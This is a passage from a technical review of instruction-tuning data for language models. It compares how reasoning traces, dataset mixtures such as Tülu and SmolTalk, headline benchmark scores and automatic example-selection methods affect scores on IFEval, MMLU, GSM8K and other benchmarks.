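The model can still follow instructions, since it scores 90.5 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it scores almost the same as the base model does after training on long traces. If the IFEval script checks the trace along with the answer, the model will fail requirements such as word limits even if the answer meets them. Huan and colleagues don't say whether they removed the traces before scoring.

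Some failures would matter to a user under any scoring rule. One of the paper's examples is a prompt for a resignation email that must start by repeating the request word for word. The model trained on long reasoning debates the instructions, repeats itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never writes the email. Huan and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token in this test, so some randomness might have prevented this failure.

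Long-range recall may be a more genuine loss. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that training on reasoning traces made HypeNet-5B and HypeNet-9B worse at retrieving information from long texts. Training the same models on Tulu 3 data largely preserved that ability and often improved it. According to the paper, each step of a trace depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training on traces strengthens short-range connections and weakens long-range ones.

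### Longer training on the same kind of data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, challenge the idea that maths traces generally damage other skills. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 maths problems with correct long responses from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, their results resembled Huan and colleagues', with large gains in maths and losses on IFEval and AlpacaEval. When they continued training to eight epochs, many of the other scores recovered from an initial fall and finished above the base model's.

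Ren and colleagues compared this dataset with three alternatives. One kept the same final answers and short explanations but removed the reasoning. Another used NuminaMath solutions, which they treat as lower in quality. The last had long traces about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. These are the scores after eight epochs:

| Benchmark | Base | Long maths traces | Reasoning removed | NuminaMath | Countdown traces |
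|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 62.7 | 72.3 |
| AlpacaEval (reward-model score) | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 | −0.45 | 1.36 |

The Countdown result suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over between subjects. Countdown is a game about combining numbers and contains no science or programming, yet training on its traces raised scores in both. Code traces also helped with maths. A model trained on 20,000 code traces scored 60.3 on AIME 2024, not far below the 66.0 from maths traces, and did much better on LiveCodeBench (66.9 against 55.1).

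Removing the reasoning gave the best IFEval and AlpacaEval scores but lost most of the gain in maths. The short version therefore suits developers who care mainly about chat, and the long one suits those who care about competition maths, though both contain the same problems and final answers. Ren and colleagues also found that the long traces weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests far more than the short version did.

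#### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training explains part of the difference. Huan and colleagues' supervised runs lasted 1.5 epochs, or about 140 updates, compared with 640 for Ren and colleagues. But more updates alone aren't enough. When Ren and colleagues made 640 updates in a single pass, using smaller batches, the model's final IFEval score was 59.8, below the base model's. Eight passes through 2,500 examples, also with 640 updates, gave 63.4.

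How the teams tested their models probably matters more for the largest losses. The single-pass run lost 4.4 points on IFEval, while Huan and colleagues' long-reasoning model lost 26.9. The two teams also got very different HaluEval scores for the untouched base model, 35.7 and 54.7, which training can't explain. Training on the same short maths responses lowered IFEval by 28 points in one study and raised it by 7.5 in the other. Ren and colleagues sampled with some randomness and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. A loss of a few points after brief training is well supported, but 27 points seems to overestimate the ability lost.

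Ren and colleagues found that responses grew sharply during the early fall in scores, then shortened as scores recovered. The longest responses tended to coincide with the worst scores. Early in training, the model wrote long responses but kept following unproductive lines of thought. Some responses may also have reached the token limit before giving an answer. Counting unfinished responses at each stage would show how much of the fall came from the limit.

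Some tokens in a reasoning trace are not useful. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that deleting a random 20% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's traces before training Qwen3-8B on them raised the model's score on BeyondAIME, a maths benchmark, by 5% of its original value. This is another reason to doubt that length itself produced the high maths scores that *OpenDataArena* associates with long responses. Deleting steps from the traces of another teacher, gpt-oss-120b, did much more harm, so the amount of padding depends on the teacher.

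Longer training doesn't help every model equally. InternLM2.5-20B gained 27 points on MATH500 after eight epochs on the long traces, but its IFEval score still fell from 51.1 to 46.9. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer responses without learning the useful habits. *ReEfBench* (2026) similarly reports that smaller students of a 32B Qwen3 teacher reflected on their work at least as often as the teacher, but the quality of the reflection fell as the students got smaller. OpenThinker3-7B shows that a small model can still gain a great deal in maths and code, at least when trained on 1.2 million examples.

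### Following instructions while solving problems

IFEval mostly contains everyday requests, which aren't what reasoning models are for. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds demands to maths problems, such as "answer in Chinese", "use no commas" or "end with this exact phrase". Its 420 problems range from GSM8K to AIME and carry one, two or three demands each. A response passes only if a program finds that it meets every demand.

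Even the best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, passed only 50.7% of the time. Most models also solved fewer maths problems when given the added demands. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model fell from 65.2% to 48.6%, while Qwen3-8B fell only from 69.5% to 66.4%.

These scores can't show which training data causes the problem, because the models differ in almost every respect. Some of the lowest scores belong to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a pair of models trained by reinforcement learning, so avoiding supervised fine-tuning on traces doesn't guarantee good instruction following. Fu and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. They report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved reasoning but weakened instruction following. Huan and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning slightly improved IFEval scores. The two studies used different tests, and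 their training runs may also have produced reasoning of different lengths.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. In their experiments, forcing models to reason more briefly improved compliance with instructions but lowered accuracy. Truncation may also contribute, because they stopped every response at 16,384 tokens, and a response cut off there can't end with a required phrase.

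Instructions about the trace itself are even harder for these models to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions on the language, format and length of the reasoning, and even the best open model followed them in fewer than a quarter of its traces. An IFEval score may not reveal this weakness if it covers only the final answer.

### Short answers and switchable reasoning

Adding ordinary short responses to preserve chat and instruction following can damage reasoning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers without any reasoning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. Training a chat model on long traces has the opposite effect.

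Training on a mix of long reasoning traces and short answers does less harm than training on short answers alone, but it may not remove the conflict between them. *ReEfBench* compared Qwen3 models trained purely for long reasoning with versions trained on both long and short responses, and suggests that the short responses can make a model less likely to reason at length when a problem needs it. The paper compared finished models, so other differences in their training could be responsible.

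Another solution is to train one model on both long-trace and short responses, with a different control marker for each, so that the user can switch between them. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that training on long traces first and then on both kinds together gave shorter answers with reasoning off than mixing both from the start. The paper's hypothesis is that long traces dominate the weight updates in a simple mixture and keep the model from learning the short style well, which is plausible because they contain many more tokens.

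Released models still don't switch cleanly between reasoning and answering directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that turning reasoning off gives a milder form of reasoning rather than a distinct way of answering. Guha and colleagues saw the same problem in Nvidia's switchable Nemotron-Nano-8B, where 1,681 of 3,127 responses with reasoning off still opened with the marker that begins a trace. Turning reasoning off still cut the model's AIME 2024 score from 61.3 to 4.0. Its LiveCodeBench score barely moved, from 68.4 to 67.1, so a developer who tested the switch only on code would conclude that the reasoning was unnecessary.

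## What combining datasets fixes and what it does not

Developers usually train final chat models on a mixture of instruction datasets, so that each can cover skills the others lack. Wang and colleagues tried this in the Tülu study, and later open recipes use larger mixtures and newer base models.

### The Tülu mixtures

Wang and colleagues built two mixtures by simply concatenating datasets. Their human mixture combines Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant 1, and leaves out SuperNI because Flan V2 already includes most of its tasks. The Human+GPT mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, bringing the total to about 490,000 examples. ShareGPT supplies about a third of these examples but, because its responses are long, at least two-thirds of the response tokens.

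The second row of this table gives the highest score that any single dataset achieved in each column.

| Training data, LLaMA 13B | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval (pass@10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Best single dataset | 42.0 | 50.6 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 36.6 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 39.2 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
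| Human+GPT mixture | 45.2 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The Human+GPT mixture has the best average score. Unlike any single dataset, it beats the base model on all five benchmarks where the base model was scored. But it is the best training set on only two of the six benchmarks, and its lead on GSM8K is one problem out of 200. It roughly matches the best single dataset on four benchmarks and falls clearly short on TyDiQA and AlpacaEval.

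These scores differ from the average of what the component datasets achieve alone. CoT makes up a fifth of the examples and only about 6% of the response tokens, yet the mixture does as well on GSM8K as CoT alone. But on AlpacaEval, the mixture scores 14 points below ShareGPT alone.

One plausible reason is that a model can learn two ways of answering if it can infer from the prompt which to use. The GSM8K prompt contains eight worked solutions, so it clearly indicates the kind of reasoning found in CoT. An AlpacaEval prompt contains only a request. Answers to such requests are short in Dolly and long in ShareGPT, and a model trained on both may write answers of intermediate length.

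TyDiQA fits this explanation too. Four of the seven datasets lower the score when used alone, but the mixture raises it by 2.4 points. The other three (CoT, Flan V2 and Dolly) have short responses, and these may be enough to teach the model to answer with a short phrase when the worked example does.

Combining datasets can also weaken good behaviour that one of them produces alone. At 13B, the model trained on Open Assistant 1 alone produced toxic text for 5.2% of the ToxiGen prompts, but the model trained on the human mixture, which includes Open Assistant 1, did so for 76.9%. The model trained on the Human+GPT mixture did so for only 0.1%, but it scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, compared with 60.0 for the model trained on ShareGPT alone.

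Training on the Human+GPT mixture also lowers the base model's scores on some versions of the tests. The score on GSM8K without written reasoning falls from 7.0 to 4.5, and on TyDiQA without a supplied passage from 11.5 to 9.2.

### Smaller gains on stronger base models

Wang and colleagues trained all four sizes of LLaMA on the Human+GPT mixture. These are the gains over each base model:

| Base model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval |
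|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +13.3 | +15.0 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +8.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | +7.0 | +26.0 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +7.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | +3.1 | +17.0 | +2.4 | −3.4 | +5.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | +0.5 | +9.0 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +2.5 |

At 65B, mixing still prevents the worst loss. Training on ShareGPT alone lowers TyDiQA by 25.2 points, while the mixture leaves it almost unchanged. But all three 65B models lose points on BBH (3.7 with the mixture, 3.3 with the human mixture and 2.3 with ShareGPT).

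The two mixtures lower BBH scores only when the model writes out its reasoning. When the 65B model gives just an answer, the Human+GPT mixture raises its score from 46.2 to 48.4 and the human mixture to 53.1, while ShareGPT alone lowers it to 40.0. The models trained on the mixtures can probably still do the tasks, but they may write worse reasoning than the base model, which has only the worked examples to imitate.

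The mixture's average advantage also shrinks as models get larger. At 65B, the mixture averages 56.7, compared with 56.3 for ShareGPT alone. If the average includes both versions of each test, ShareGPT scores higher, 48.1 against 47.0.

According to Wang and colleagues, instruction tuning doesn't improve abilities that are already strong in the base model. Their 30B and 65B runs used a lower learning rate than the smaller runs and cut examples off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, so size was not the only difference. Comparing LLaMA-2 13B with LLaMA 13B is a cleaner test because the two models are the same size and were tuned with the same settings. Before tuning, LLaMA-2 13B scores almost ten points higher on MMLU, and the mixture adds only 0.3 points, compared with 7.0 for LLaMA 13B. But its GSM8K score rises by 28 points, slightly more than LLaMA 13B's. A stronger base model therefore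 has less to gain on MMLU, where tuning mostly teaches the question format, but it can still gain a lot on a skill that the mixture trains directly.

### Tülu 2

In November 2023, Ivison and colleagues released Tülu 2 with a revised mixture. They halved Flan V2 and CoT, dropped Dolly, kept only the highest-rated Open Assistant conversations and added newer data written by GPT models. The new mixture has 326,154 examples, a third fewer than the old one. The table shows how LLaMA-2's scores changed when the new mixture replaced the old one. Lower is better for ToxiGen.

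| Model size | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +1.2 | −3.0 | +4.3 | −6.5 | +3.0 | +9.4 | −32.9 | +9.4 |
| 13B | +3.1 | −7.0 | −1.1 | −5.6 | +10.1 | +11.2 | −17.0 | +10.5 |
| 70B | 0.0 | −1.5 | +0.9 | −3.2 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +0.5 | +4.3 |

The new mixture does better on chat, code and truthfulness but worse on GSM8K and TyDiQA at every model size. Ivison and colleagues attribute the GSM8K losses to the smaller share of CoT data, which contains GSM8K's training problems. They also write that BBH scores improved consistently, but they fell slightly at 13B.

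The paper reports that the new mixture improved the average by 13% at 7B but only 1% at 70B, and suggests that data quality may matter less for larger models. Much of that difference comes from ToxiGen, the toxicity benchmark, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 7B model's gain. The 70B model already gave no toxic responses with the old mixture, so it could not improve there. Without ToxiGen, the average gains are 2.5 points at 7B, 3.0 at 13B and 1.1 at 70B. The gain is still smallest for the largest model, but it doesn't shrink steadily with size.

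#### The loss on TyDiQA

The new mixture leaves all three models below their base scores on TyDiQA, by 4.8 points at 7B, 3.3 at 13B and 9.0 at 70B. Ivison and colleagues blame the lack of multilingual data. But their next experiment suggests that the length of the answers matters too. They trained the models further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. This made chat responses longer and lowered TyDiQA again:

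| Model size | Increase in length of chat responses | Further change in TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 15% | −1.9 |
| 13B | 37% | −13.5 |
| 70B | 40% | −17.8 |

The 7B model's responses grew the least, and its score dropped the least. A lack of multilingual data doesn't easily explain this, because all three models were trained on the same pairs. However, three models is a small sample, and the larger ones also had higher scores to lose.

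How a developer trains on a mixture also affects what the model loses. Ivison and colleagues repeated the 70B run with QLoRA, a low-memory form of LoRA. The QLoRA model scored 60.9 on TyDiQA, close to the base model's 62.6, whereas full fine-tuning lowered the score to 53.6. The QLoRA model also did better than the fully fine-tuned one on BBH (71.6 against 68.4), but it gained less on AlpacaEval (78.6 against 86.6) and GSM8K (64.5 against 73.0).

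### Removing one skill's data at a time

*Tulu 3* describes a more deliberate way to build a mixture. The team first made a separate mixture for each skill, keeping whichever scored best on that skill and ignoring other scores. The models trained on these mixtures gave a rough upper limit for each skill. The team then combined the mixtures and kept adding and removing datasets to bring the weaker skills closer to their limits.

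To test the result, the team retrained Llama 3.1 8B several times, each time leaving out one part of the mixture. Leaving out the safety data greatly changed only the safety score. The other runs left out WildChat's real conversations, the maths data or the "persona" data, which contains maths, programming and instruction-following prompts that the team had GPT-4o write from the viewpoints of many invented people.

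| Benchmark | Full mixture | Without WildChat | Without persona data | Without maths data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | −1.6 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| BBH | 67.9 | −2.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| DROP | 61.3 | −2.0 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −12.1 |
| MATH | 31.5 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −8.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | −2.7 | −19.2 | −2.2 |
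| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average of all twelve scores | 60.1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

Removing one part of the data mainly hurts the skill that part targets. WildChat is the partial exception, since removing it lowers most scores a little. No removal raises any score by more than 2.1 points, so the parts of this mixture don't seem to interfere with each other much. For example, maths data makes up over a third of the prompts, but removing it barely helps chat, code or knowledge.

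The large effect of the persona data on IFEval calls for some caution, because the model practised the kinds of demand that the test checks. The effect probably comes from about 30,000 instruction-following examples, only 3% of the mixture, which the team wrote to cover 25 types of demand defined in IFEval. *Tulu 3* also states that the GSM8K score drops without the persona data, but its table shows a slight rise, presumably because the remaining maths data was enough.

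Small differences in the table may be noise. The full mixture's score comes from the best of five training runs with different seeds, whose averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so the comparison slightly favours it. At 70B, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, so comparing single runs at that size wouldn't reliably reveal changes in the average as small as those in the table.

Compared with the Tülu 2 mixture on the same 8B model, the new mixture raises ten of the twelve scores, including IFEval by 30.5 points. TruthfulQA falls by 2.6 points at 8B and 2.1 at 70B. It also fell as the team trained on larger portions of the new mixture.

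Broad coverage is the main reason the Tülu 3 mixture beats its rivals on average. The model trained on RLHFlow SFT V2 scores higher than the Tülu 3 model on seven of the twelve measures, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. But the Tülu 3 model averages 4.1 points more because it leads by 20.1 points on IFEval and 49.6 on safety.

### Two large mixtures on one base model

The *Tulu 3* comparisons don't include the untuned Llama model, so they can't show which benchmark scores the mixture lowers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *Fixing It in Post*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 mixture and on SmolTalk, a mixture of about 1.1 million examples designed for small chat models. By their count, 95% of the Tülu 3 examples have a single turn, while 70% of the SmolTalk examples have several.

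The table shows each mixture's gains over the base model, including those of TuluTalk, a third mixture that Djuhera and colleagues selected from the other two. It omits GPQA and MuSR because the paper prints the same scores for both benchmarks. The averages still include both and appear sound, because they agree with the paper's other averages if one of the two rows is a copying error.

| Benchmark | Base score | Tülu 3 mixture | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
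|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | +1.2 | +10.5 | +7.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.7 | −0.1 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| BBH | 46.5 | −7.4 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | 76.9 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| IFEval | 12.5 | +61.6 | +62.1 | +62.4 |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | +23.7 | +24.1 | +24.2 |
| MATH | 6.0 | +6.3 | +4.5 | +6.0 |
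| HumanEval (pass@1) | 34.8 | +23.8 | +19.8 | +21.7 |
| HumanEval+ (pass@1) | 28.7 | +16.7 | +15.6 | +15.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 41.7 | +8.6 | +9.6 | +9.9 |

SmolTalk has the higher average of the two original mixtures (51.4 against 50.3), but the Tülu 3 mixture does better on HumanEval (58.5 against 54.5). Both give large gains on benchmarks where the base model did badly, but help much less elsewhere. IFEval alone accounts for about half of each mixture's average gain. The Tülu 3 mixture's average gain comes entirely from IFEval, GSM8K and the two HumanEval tests, and its changes on the other ten benchmarks add up to a slight loss.

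The largest loss is on BBH, where the Tülu 3 mixture lowers the score by 7.4 points to 39.1. In the Tülu 3 team's tests, which use written reasoning, a model trained on the same mixture scored 67.9. A gap that wide suggests Djuhera and colleagues used a version without written reasoning, so their result may not apply when the model writes out its reasoning. We don't have a base model score from the Tülu 3 team's test, so we can't tell whether the mixture lowers the score there too.

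Djuhera and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The Tülu 3 mixture raised its BBH score by 2.6 points but lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 7.0. The untuned SmolLM2 scores well below Llama on BBH (34.0 against 46.5) but almost as high on ARC-Challenge (51.5 against 54.7). So a small model can also lose points on a test where it was already strong for its size.

### Filtering a mixture by quality

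To build TuluTalk, Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the quality of each prompt and response and label the type of task. They first tested their selection rules on samples of about 100,000 examples from each source. Keeping only the highest-rated examples left about 80,000. They then added 3,000 examples with slightly lower ratings from task types that had become rare.

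| Training data, Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 sample, 100,000 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 48.1 |
| SmolTalk sample, 100,000 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 48.9 |
| Filtered by quality, 80,000 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 48.3 |
| Rare task types restored, 83,000 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 48.6 |

Filtering by quality alone gave lower IFEval and HumanEval scores than either sample. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. For example, requests for information made up 12% of the filtered data, compared with 25% of the Tülu 3 sample and 20% of SmolTalk. Restoring the rare task types raised the HumanEval score again, but IFEval fell slightly further. On SmolLM2, the same step raised IFEval by 3.3 points.

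A quality filter could plausibly create gaps, since a judge may rate some kinds of task lower than others, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does. The HumanEval recovery is four problems out of 164, the IFEval differences are also small, and the unfiltered SmolTalk sample still has the best average.

The full TuluTalk mixture has 808,000 examples, about a quarter fewer than SmolTalk. Its average score is only 0.2 points higher than SmolTalk's, less than the spread between seeds in the Tülu 3 team's 8B runs, so the two are best treated as tied. Matching SmolTalk with fewer examples is still useful. On seven of the twelve benchmarks in the table of gains, TuluTalk scores between its two source datasets. For example, it loses less on BBH than the Tülu 3 mixture but more than SmolTalk.

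### Conflicts that mixing leaves

Mixing datasets can fill a gap in coverage without much harm to other skills. In Tülu 3, adding maths or instruction-following data raised scores on the matching benchmarks with little loss on the others. Conflicts between datasets that teach different responses to similar prompts are harder to resolve, because strengthening one response usually weakens the other.

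Such conflicts can also arise from how developers choose examples. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports an experiment that selected training data by scoring examples on properties such as length. The settings tuned for maths gave 42.5 on AIME 2024 and 20.4 on LiveCodeBench, while those that worked best for code gave 28.3 and 25.2. AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the AIME gap is uncertain, but each choice clearly favoured its own subject.

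Long reasoning traces and direct answers conflict more directly, because they are different ways to respond to the same question. *Olmo 3* (2025), a more recent open recipe, describes separate Think and Instruct models. For the Instruct model, the developers removed any reasoning traces from the examples and kept the answers. They started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, and report that this made the Instruct model significantly better. Training on the two kinds of data in sequence may therefore keep some of the benefit of the traces while leaving the final model with one consistent way of answering.

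The Olmo 3 team chose the Instruct mixture partly through experiments on the older Olmo 2. That saves time, but Harada and colleagues found that two datasets with similar effects on one base model can conflict on another. A mixture that works well on the older model therefore still needs testing on the new one.

When instruction tuning lowers a strong base model's scores, the losses are harder to fix by adding more varied data. The Tülu 2 mixture drew on eleven sources and still lowered LLaMA-2 70B's TyDiQA score by 9 points. The Tülu 3 mixture is almost three times as large, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In these cases, more data helps only if it improves the model's existing abilities or at least keeps it answering in the format the test requires.

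## Choosing data by one headline score

Developers choosing between single datasets or mixtures usually rank them by a headline score, which may be one benchmark or an average of several. The Tülu results on LLaMA 13B show that the choice of headline score changes which dataset ranks first.

### A worked example

The table below shows which of the twelve datasets leads under each of six possible headline scores. Wang and colleagues published the first three scores, and the last three are calculated from their results. A dataset's mean rank is its average position among the twelve, so a lower number is better.

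| Headline score | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Flan V2 (50.6) | SuperNI (49.7) |
| AlpacaEval | ShareGPT (70.5) | GPT4-Alpaca (63.1) |
| Average of all six benchmarks | ShareGPT (42.0) | GPT4-Alpaca (37.6) |
| Average without AlpacaEval | CoT (39.5) | ShareGPT (36.3) |
| Mean rank on all six benchmarks | ShareGPT (3.8) | GPT4-Alpaca (4.8) |
| Mean rank without AlpacaEval | Flan V2 (3.8) | CoT (4.2) |

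A developer choosing data by MMLU score alone would pick Flan V2. The resulting model wins only 3.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, the lowest rate of the twelve models, and its HumanEval score is 16.8, down from the base model's 28.6. Choosing by AlpacaEval instead would lead to ShareGPT, which lowers the TyDiQA score from 43.2 to 30.5.

The risk depends on how similarly the benchmarks rank the datasets. Across the twelve datasets, AlpacaEval has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with HumanEval, −0.14 with MMLU and −0.91 with TyDiQA (again calculated from the published scores). The best dataset for chat is therefore likely to be good for HumanEval but among the worst for TyDiQA, probably because long answers raise AlpacaEval scores and lower TyDiQA scores. A dataset's chat score barely predicts its MMLU score.

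### How one benchmark can decide an average

Averaging all six benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because a single benchmark can still change the ranking. ShareGPT has the highest average at 42.0, and CoT is fourth at 33.9. Without AlpacaEval, CoT averages 39.5 and ShareGPT 36.3.

The order changes because AlpacaEval win rates vary much more than the other scores. They span 67 points, from 3.2 to 70.5, while scores on the other five benchmarks span 20 to 37 points. A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight, but the benchmark on which the datasets differ most has the most influence on their order. ShareGPT beats CoT by 64.5 points on AlpacaEval, which adds 64.5/6, or about 10.8 points, to its lead in the average. The other five benchmarks together reduce that lead by only 2.7 points.

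Suppose AlpacaEval has weight w and the other five benchmarks share the rest equally. ShareGPT then beats CoT when

$$36.3(1-w) + 70.5w > 39.5(1-w) + 6.0w$$

This holds for any w above about 0.05, and the plain average uses 0.17. A developer would prefer CoT on this measure only if they gave chat almost no weight.

AlpacaEval's influence also depends on the opponent. If the same models were compared with a much stronger opponent than Davinci-003, all twelve win rates would probably be close to zero, and AlpacaEval would hardly affect the average.

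The six-benchmark average can't show whether a dataset improved on the base model, because the base model has no AlpacaEval score. On the other five benchmarks the base model averages 33.6, and only CoT, ShareGPT, Flan V2 and Dolly average higher. GPT4-Alpaca and Open Assistant 1 rank second and third in the six-benchmark average but fall below the base model's average on those five.

Ranks avoid the problem of unequal spread. ShareGPT still has the best mean rank because it is third or better on five benchmarks, although it is eleventh of twelve on TyDiQA. So the wide spread of win rates isn't the only reason for its lead. But ranks ignore the size of each gap. CoT's 13-point lead on GSM8K counts the same as its 1.1-point lead on BBH, which could easily be noise. The developer also still has to decide how much chat matters, because without AlpacaEval, Flan V2 has the best mean rank and CoT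 has the best average.

### Automatic selection of examples

The same problem arises when software chooses individual training examples. A selection method scores every example in a large pool and keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed number, called the budget. Developers often show that a model trained on the selection beats one trained on the whole pool. A stricter test compares the selection with a random sample of the same size, which takes almost no effort to draw.

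Diddee and Ippolito compared four selection methods with random draws on LLaMA 7B, using up to 10,000 examples from each of four datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, a Flan collection and Evol-Instruct). Random selection was the worst option on MMLU for every dataset, but it was competitive on a wider average of tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, especially with larger samples. Readers who saw only the MMLU results would therefore conclude that selection works, but they might conclude from the wider average that it hardly matters.

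The best selection method also depends on how many examples are selected. For Dolly, the Cherry method had the best AlpacaEval result with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and it did so with a trade-off. AlpacaEval and IFEval agreed weakly at small budgets and almost disagreed at large ones, so a developer with a larger budget would have to choose between them.

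Selection can also cost more than it saves. Choosing examples from Alpaca's 52,000 cost about $111 in rented computing with Cherry and $34 with DEITA, while training on all of them cost $16. The methods do identify useful examples, though. When Diddee and Ippolito removed every example that any method had picked and trained models on a random sample of the rest, those models usually did worse than all the others.

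#### Random selection from larger pools

Instruction datasets are now often much larger than Alpaca. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six data-selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and they also made five random draws of the same size. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on each selection.

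Most selections scored no better than the random draws. In a significance test, none of the six methods was reliably better than random selection for either model or data pool. But the test is weak evidence that the methods and random selection perform equally, because it appears to combine scores from different benchmarks. If one benchmark's scores were near 40 and another's near 80, that spread would hide a difference of two or three points between methods.

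A method called ZIP, which favours data that is hard to compress, beat all five random draws on WildChat for both models, but it beat the best draw by only 1.0 and 0.2 points. On OpenHermes it scored within the range of the random draws. Selecting long examples from each topic cluster worked better for Llama 3, averaging 56.2 on OpenHermes compared with 54.0 for the best random draw, but it gave Qwen2 no such advantage.

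The five draws also show how much scores vary when nothing changes except the random choices. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Benchmark | Base model | OpenHermes, five draws | WildChat, five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 60.9 | 60.8 to 64.7 | 62.4 to 64.9 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 53.9 to 59.7 | 52.6 to 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 37.6 | 42.1 to 49.0 | 43.9 to 51.9 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 62.7 to 63.8 | 63.3 to 64.5 |
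| IFEval (strict scoring) | 19.4 | 39.2 to 44.6 | 39.4 to 44.2 |
| Average | 43.2 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 52.8 to 54.4 |

All ten samples of WildChat lower MMLU and raise HumanEval and IFEval, so those effects are clear. On GSM8K, one sample lowers the score by 2.5 points and another raises it by 5.2, so a developer who trained on only one sample could report either that WildChat hurts maths or that it helps.

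The average in the last row is biased toward instruction following because it counts IFEval twice, once with strict scoring and once with lenient scoring. IFEval therefore has a third of the weight, more than any other benchmark, and it also shows by far the largest gain over the base model.

#### A selection method with opposite effects

One of the six methods uses a measure called instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which is also the basis of Cherry. In the version that Xia and colleagues describe, it compares how well a model predicts an answer A with and without the question Q:

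$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

Here s is the average loss per token. If the loss is 2.0 without the question and 1.2 with it, the IFD is 0.6. A value near 1 means the question barely helps the model predict the answer, and the method ranks such examples as the most valuable.

On OpenHermes, IFD gave Qwen2 the highest HumanEval score of any selection, 68.5, compared with 59.3 to 64.3 for the random draws. It also gave the lowest MMLU score, 56.7, compared with 70.2 for the base model and at least 67.9 for every random draw. Someone choosing data by HumanEval alone would therefore pick IFD and miss the 13.5-point drop in MMLU from the base model. The instructions IFD picked were very short, averaging 42 tokens, which may be related to the drop. On WildChat, Qwen2 scored 68.0 on MMLU after IFD selection, so the method doesn't always cause such a large drop.

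Han and Huang found a similar conflict between selection methods when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10% of GPT4-Alpaca. IFD gave a higher win rate than DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 (7.6% against 5.3%), but a lower BBH score (35.5 against 40.9). They conclude that different selection criteria improve different abilities. Their other results suggest that these strengths also depend on the dataset, because IFD beat DEITA on both benchmarks with data from WizardLM.

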